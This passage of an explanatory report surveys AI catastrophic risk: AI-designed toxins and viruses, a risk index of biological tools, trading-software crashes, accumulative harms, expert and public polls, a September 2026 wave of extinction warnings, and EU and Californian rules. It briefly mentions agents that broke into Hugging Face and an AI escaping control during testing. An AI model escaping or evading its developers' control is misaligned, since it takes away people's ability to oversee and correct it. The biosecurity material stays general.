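However, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out that the researchers made none of the molecules. They also deliberately stopped before narrowing down the list. So nobody knows how many of the 40,000 are as toxic as predicted, or how many could exist as stable substances. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that such programmes have repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed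 up the work.

The uplift may also be small because governments and terrorists already know of extremely toxic chemicals, and a longer list doesn't help them make or spread one. Biology is the more likely source of a catastrophe, because an infectious disease can spread from a few people to millions, while a chemical harms only the people it reaches.

AI has designed working viruses, though not ones that infect people. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write whole genomes based on a small virus that attacks bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that 16 of the viruses worked when the researchers made and tested them. Earlier models had designed only single proteins or a few genes. Such viruses could be useful as an alternative to antibiotics.

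It is still a long way from a pandemic. The researchers started from a very simple virus that scientists understand unusually well. Chan and colleagues cite later work which found that Evo 2 could produce working genomes only if these were fairly close to known ones, although they don't take this as proof of safety. A dangerous human virus would also have to infect people, make them seriously ill and spread efficiently, and models are poor at predicting such things. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

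### How many tools are worrying?

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to survey all AI-enabled biological tools and found about 1,100 from 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The researchers chose 57 of the most advanced tools for closer study, from eight categories such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They scored each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the main results, and Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains the labels:

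| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | consider action |
| The rest | 29 | 51% | no immediate action |

Chan and colleagues add that 61.5% of the most worrying group, which would be 8 of the 13, were fully open-source. Developers can't recall a tool once they have released it. The index showed no link between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to obtain, so developers were not generally keeping the riskier tools more private.

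The 23% applies only to the advanced tools that the researchers picked, and the share among all 1,100 is probably much lower. A red rating is a judgement about what a tool might contribute, not a record of harm. Some of the red tools predict how a virus might change to escape immunity, which vaccine designers also need to know.

Many of these tools need only modest computing power, so Zakaria warns that controls designed for the largest AI models, such as export restrictions on hardware, may miss them.

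### Why a design is not a weapon

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubted that either chatbots or biological tools posed an immediate risk. They found the research speculative and often poorly documented. They argued that even good tools made mistakes when their results were used outside the computer. AlphaFold's predicted structures, for instance, had worked less well than measured ones in some drug research.

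They argue more broadly that information is only an early part of a biological attack. Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and each stage can fail. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of succeeding at everything after that. Its overall chance is 0.5%. An AI that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this only to 1%. Help with the later stages could make a much bigger difference.

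This argument has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. It did kill more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Much laboratory skill is tacit, which means people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If AI made such people more common, even a tiny share with terrible intentions could matter. The chance that at least one of them carries out an attack is

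1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of people who could do it and p is the chance that any one of them will. If p is one in a million (an invented figure), 30,000 people give a chance of about 3%. Three million people would give a chance of about 95%. This is why Bostrom worries so much about ease of use, and why laboratory skill is such an important barrier.

Peppin and colleagues wrote before AI had designed a working virus, so their scepticism about biological tools now looks somewhat dated. Their point about practical skill has held up better. Despite their scepticism, they recommended that researchers pay more attention to AI built for biology, rather than to all general-purpose AI.

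### Chatbots and specialist tools

Most trials of uplift have studied chatbots. An early classroom exercise suggested that they could give students dangerous help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies did:

| Study | Participants | Task | Difference that AI made |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | written plans | none that was statistically significant |
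| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | written answers | at most a mild improvement, not significant |
| Trial with mid-2025 models | 153, mostly novices | laboratory work | no significant rise in completed tasks, modest progress on intermediate steps |
| Study published in 2026 | novices | eight sets of computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The first two studies were small, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the AI made no difference. They also used models that are now very old. The ratio of 4.16 is large, but it doesn't show how well the novices did. They could have improved from 5% to 21%, or from 20% to 83%. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps much more with digital work than with physical work. They also mention an analysis according to which the laboratory trial understates the risk, because written instructions can replace more practical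 experience than people assume.

Good laboratory evidence is scarce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that there had been few public attempts to measure how much AI helps people carry out real experiments, as opposed to planning them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

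Specialist tools provide a different kind of help from chatbots. A chatbot can explain biology to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. On one test of troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. A biological design tool produces a sequence or a prediction, usually without being able to explain it. A beginner may not know what to ask for, how to run the software or what to do with the result, but an expert could use it to attempt something that no expert could do before.

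The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes the two dangers as lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the more immediate problem. But the ceiling matters more for a catastrophe, because a thousand more people able to do something mildly dangerous may be less of a threat than one group able to create a disease worse than any in nature.

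No trial in the table measured how much specialist tools help people, so the two kinds of uplift can't be compared in numbers. Studies of specialist tools mostly show what the tools can produce, not how much they help someone who wants to do harm. State laboratories already have experts, so they might gain the least in relative terms, but they could do the most with a small improvement.

The division is also breaking down. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general-purpose agent could choose specialist tools, run them and interpret the results for a user who couldn't. Agents have done some of this in early tests. Claude has designed new proteins that worked in the laboratory, and junior researchers have successfully edited genes using a plan from a team of AI agents. In three experiments, a language model wrote instructions that correctly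 guided a laboratory robot.

If such systems improve, the most dangerous combination may be a general-purpose agent with a narrow tool. The agent would only have to replace some of the expertise that a person now needs to misuse the tool, which wouldn't require surpassing people in every field. A narrow tool alone could still contribute to a catastrophe if an expert used it, but there is no public evidence that today's tools would be enough.

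### Accidents at machine speed

Software can also do great damage without anyone intending it, particularly when it acts too fast for people to intervene and the parts of a system react immediately to one another. Engineers call such a system tightly coupled. Two accidents in financial markets show how simple such software can be.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the American stock market. According to the US regulators' report, the firm's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of the price. The feedback worked like this:

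1. The program sold contracts, and high-speed trading programs bought many of them.
2. Those programs quickly sold the contracts on, often to one another. This raised the volume of trading, though there were few new buyers who wanted to keep them.
3. The selling program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster.

If trading rose from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, for example, the program's target would rise from 3,600 to 7,200, even if the extra trades were only the same contracts changing hands. As prices fell, many other traders' systems paused, leaving still fewer buyers.

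The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before it recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices returned to reasonable levels within about 20 minutes. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day, but the speed of the crash still depended on automation.

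Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a simpler accident on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which the new system's signal accidentally switched on. That function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when an order was complete.

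Knight's system was meant to handle 212 customer orders, but in 45 minutes it made about 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old function to run on those as well. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days and soon merged with a rival.

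Neither accident involved anything that most people would now call AI. The selling program followed a simple rule, and Knight's server couldn't count the shares it had bought. But the damage was limited because exchanges could pause trading and cancel the strangest trades, and a bankrupt firm can be replaced.

The same sort of failure would be far worse if the software controlled weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. If the government had connected this narrow system directly to its own missiles, the error could have started a nuclear war. A narrow system can therefore cause a catastrophe if people give it control of something dangerous enough. A more intelligent system might have avoided this error, although it could also have encouraged the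 government to remove the duty officer from the process.

### Many small harms

A catastrophe might also have no single cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI systems, none of which has to be very powerful, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

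Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust their governments or one another, they can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

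The idea connects harms that people usually discuss separately. A deepfake that seems trivial by itself could make a later emergency, such as a blackout, more dangerous by eroding trust in official announcements. This route ends in a breakdown, whereas in gradual disempowerment people could lose control while the economy kept running.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

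A related objection is that societies recover between shocks. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each shock does 10 points of damage, and society repairs a fixed share, r, of all the accumulated damage before the next one. The damage just after shock number n is

D(n) = (1 − r) × D(n − 1) + 10

If each shock does 10 points of damage and society repairs half the total before the next one, the damage goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and never exceeds 20, however many shocks there are. If society repairs only a tenth each time, the damage heads towards 100. If collapse happens at 60 points, the first society would last indefinitely and the second would collapse at the ninth shock. The numbers are invented, but they show that small harms don't accumulate without limit just because they keep coming. For that to happen, they have to arrive faster than people can repair the damage, or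 make repair harder.

Kasirzadeh argues that each disruption reduces society's ability to correct itself. If so, r would fall over time, and a society that had coped for years could suddenly stop coping. This is plausible for trust, which takes longer to rebuild than a power line. But shocks can make societies stronger. Stock exchanges introduced better safeguards after the 2010 crash, and people who have seen many deepfakes may become harder to fool. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet has a tested model of how these effects combine, and suggests using simulations and monitoring to find out.

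The cyberattack in her example blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The attack would probably require a much more capable system than the ones that spread the propaganda.

COVID-19 supports only part of Kasirzadeh's reply. It showed that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, and the same global connections helped distribute vaccines. Close connections make a worldwide collapse more likely without making it permanent. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't necessarily existential. That version is easier to defend because she doesn't have to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

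## What do people fear about AI, and does greater ability make it more frightening?

A mediocre system with access to missiles may be more dangerous than a brilliant chess program, but people don't necessarily fear it more. Fear is weak evidence of danger. Many people are more nervous in a plane than in a car, although driving kills far more people per mile. Fear still matters because it affects which dangers voters and governments try to prevent. If people mainly fear machines smarter than themselves, they may overlook the harm that less intelligent ones can do.

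### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether greater ability makes robots more frightening. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute video in the style of a documentary, which included an interview with a robot. The video came in four versions, which differed in two ways:

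- The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that copies the looks of its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid that nobody would mistake for a person.
- The robot and the narrator claimed either that new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things.

Each participant saw one version, chosen at random. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about robots in general, for example that robots threaten human safety in the long run or that advances in robotics threaten human uniqueness. They also rated their support for publicly funded robotics research.

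| Robot | Claim about ability | Threat to jobs, resources and safety (1–7) | Threat to human identity (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid | outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid | can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The claim that robots outperform people raised the perceived threat only among those who had seen the android. In that group, it increased fear for jobs and safety by 0.55 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Among those who had seen NAO, a less humanlike robot, it made no reliable difference, and average fear was slightly lower. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected ability to matter by itself, but it did not. They suggest that people may see a less humanlike robot as a tool under human control, even when it outperforms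 people.

The effect was small, with the combination of looks and ability explaining only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The experiment also used just two robots, which may have differed in friendliness or repulsiveness as well as in how human they looked. The comparison group still heard that robots could play chess and tennis, so nobody in the study rated a robot they thought was incompetent.

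Later experiments looked more at autonomy than at ability. In 2017 Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck found that people felt more threatened by robots they believed to be autonomous. The same year, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler had 92 people watch two characters hold an emotional conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same conversation, but people found it eerier if they thought an AI was producing it by itself. This experiment is closer to the case of a chatbot, which has no face but writes like a person. Neither experiment varied whether the machine outperformed people, so neither is a replication of the 2016 result.

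Outside the laboratory, people can grow more fearful of AI without thinking it much more capable. Gallup (2026) found, in a survey with Bentley University, that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Yet the share who thought AI did better than humans rose for only one task in the survey, helping students with their work, and only from 26% to 29%. One survey can't show why attitudes changed, but a growing belief that AI surpasses people doesn't look like the main reason.

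### What AI researchers expect

In the best-known survey of experts, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to about three times the median.

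The same survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 86% of respondents thought that AI making false information easy to spread, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This result can't be compared directly with the answers about extinction, because there respondents estimated a probability instead of rating their concern. Someone who thinks that false information is nearly certain to spread and that extinction has a 5% chance could still consider extinction the more serious problem, since a 5% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive comes to an average of 400 million deaths.

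The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Another group in the 2023 survey answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high, although failing to control AI is only one of the ways it could cause either outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect that year when it asked people about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Few people have practised estimating the odds of something that has never happened, and their numbers are better evidence of whether they are worried than of how likely extinction is.

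Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the survey's result to the audience having chosen to attend, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

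A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts from many countries about a wider range of dangers, 24 in all. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the experts expected the five most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Early language models could already produce false information, while some of the other harms would require much stronger systems.

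The experts also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if things continued as usual. These estimates are less alarming than they sound, because one example of a catastrophe was a loss of over $100 billion, and another was more than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a stronger sign of unease than a 5% estimate, since they would be slowing their own field. But they could fear extinction, cyberattacks or unemployment, so the result doesn't show how many of them think the danger depends on superintelligence.

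### What the public fears

Polls of Americans appear to disagree wildly about how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity:

- In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).
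- In mid-September 2026, 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 17% of all respondents called it "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
- Later that month, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

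Much of the spread probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be concerned about it and might call the risk moderate, but shouldn't call extinction likely. Growing fear can't explain the whole spread, since the lowest figure is more recent than the 53%. Conditions in a question can also raise the numbers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the subject, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree without being worried.

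Polls track fear better when they repeat the same question. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The change was larger when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about everyday effects. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

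Greater ability does not automatically make AI more frightening. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same progress in AI, so politics must affect how people respond to it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide on other AI risks, which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans call very serious.

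People worry about more than extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from its September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about a future AI threatening humanity. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, which wouldn't require a superintelligence.

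People who believe in a terrible danger don't always treat it as urgent, either. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI off their list. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get the public involved in AI policy, think that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and don't see how the story concerns their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

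### The argument of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, so he was warning about AI more capable than people, not the chatbots available then.

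Others in the field backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everybody within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano, who in 2019 had described how people might lose control slowly, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing it irreversibly in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

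The heads of the companies then joined in. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI research.

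Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, since a machine that might end the world sounds like a powerful product. In the mid-September poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders gave such warnings as marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. Coxon had anticipated this suspicion, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives sounded more worried in private than in the press. His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

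Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. They are right that a motive for exaggerating a danger doesn't make the danger unreal. The probabilities are a weaker part of the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. When several experts name 10% in the same fortnight while reading one another's posts, their estimates are not independent.

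### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harm?

Some critics think the argument is about the wrong danger. Newport doubts that anybody can build a superintelligence, but warns that the attempt could still do harm. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that people are so fixated on a future superintelligence that they forget the harm AI already does, "not because it's smarter than us" but because it makes mistakes and people are forcing it into every part of life.

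His main example is an incident reported by CNN. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also blames the military's trust in Maven, an AI tool for choosing targets, for part of the chain of errors that led to the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan makes a more political version of the charge, arguing that talk of an all-powerful future machine serves the companies building AI and draws attention away from what their systems do now.

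The ship is a good example of how an unreliable system could help start a war between nuclear powers. It doesn't show that anyone overlooked the danger because they were thinking about superintelligence, but researchers can test that claim.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. If such warnings were a distraction, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

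Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

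*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as evidence that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. It objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom", but points out that any bias she had would have favoured the distraction charge, which makes the result more convincing. The polls of autumn 2026 fit this pattern. After a month of headlines about extinction, Americans still wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep AI under control.

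The experiments show less than the paper's title suggests. Participants read only a few headlines, which is different from following months of news coverage. They could also say they were concerned about every risk, so they never had to choose between them. Legislators, newspapers and charities do have to choose, because their time, space and money are limited. Talk of superintelligence could therefore take time and money from work on deepfakes even if nobody became less worried about them. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow budgets, laws and news coverage over several years.

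Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, not trust. Marcetic's article suggests that exaggerating what AI can do makes people more willing to accept its output when it is wrong. An analyst who has read that AI will soon outthink everyone may be less likely to check what a chatbot writes about a ship. If so, stories about superhuman AI could make mediocre AI more dangerous even if they don't distract anyone. An experiment could test this by having people read such stories and counting how many of a chatbot's errors they then catch.

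## Should rules target how capable a model is or what it does?

People who mainly fear a superintelligence tend to want rules for the most capable models, while those who mainly fear fake nudes and fraud tend to want rules against particular uses. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, has both kinds of rules. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bases its rules mostly on capability.

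### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It must also have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

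A developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties still apply if the model is open source. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

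SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers above that line with annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

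- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight
- an AI that evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must also explain how they manage risks from models they use only internally. This matters for loss of control because an AI could escape during testing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

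### What a compute threshold measures

A common rule of thumb for the computation used to train a language model is

Operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and is over.

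Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so a regulator can learn that a powerful model is coming before anyone can test it. More compute has also usually produced more capable models. But the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The amount of computation used to train a model is an incomplete measure of its abilities and risks. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and a developer can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason. The total also doesn't show what data the model learned from, what safeguards it has or how many people use it. The Brussels regulation think tank CERRE (2025) argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

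A fixed threshold also captures more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising the threshold would spare developers of now-ordinary models, but it would still miss small models with one dangerous skill, which are already far below it.

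### The ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has no compute threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, specifies that developers may still build the technical ability to produce such material.

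A company may not put a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make this material. It also may not offer a system for other purposes if both of these conditions hold:

- People could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material without significant technical changes.
- It lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

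The second rule is the relevant one for a general image generator or a chatbot like Grok. The regulation's examples of safeguards include removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. A tool meant for making nude images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

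The ban also covers anyone who deploys a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who fakes a nude of a classmate at home therefore falls mainly under criminal law.

The ban does not cover everything that angered the public about Grok. It applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover a realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini, even if she never consented. Many of the images that CCDH counted as sexualised were of this kind. The ban also does not cover pictures of invented adults.

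Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification site that earns €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000. The ban may deter large platforms more than the small businesses that exist only to make fake nudes, although authorities can also order a prohibited system off the market.

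One complaint is that the standard is vague. A safeguard is "adequate" if it matches the state of the art and either prevents the material or "sufficiently" reduces the chance of it, but the regulation gives no number. A filter that stops 99.9% of abusive requests would let one through on a site that receives 1,000 of them, and 10,000 through on a platform that receives 10 million. It isn't clear whether the filter would be adequate for both.

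The digital rights network EDRi has a related objection. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The Commission's guidance was also late, as its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, 2026).

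Some vagueness is useful because a standard tied to the state of the art rises as safeguards improve, while a fixed number goes out of date, as the compute threshold has. But small developers need to know what to build, so the final guidelines will have to be more detailed than the regulation.

Enforcement is a more immediate problem. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said it would stop the abuse "at source", according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but it shows that a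 prohibition has little effect until somebody enforces it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading through their services, which may be quicker than pursuing each site.

### A protein model outside the rules

Rules for general-purpose models can miss specialized tools such as ESM3, a biological design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It can therefore design proteins that don't exist in nature.

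The model comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger two, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through the company's service, which applies a safety filter to requests.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training compute of the smallest version. That figure is almost certainly wrong. The paper also gives 771 billion training tokens, and the rule of thumb then produces

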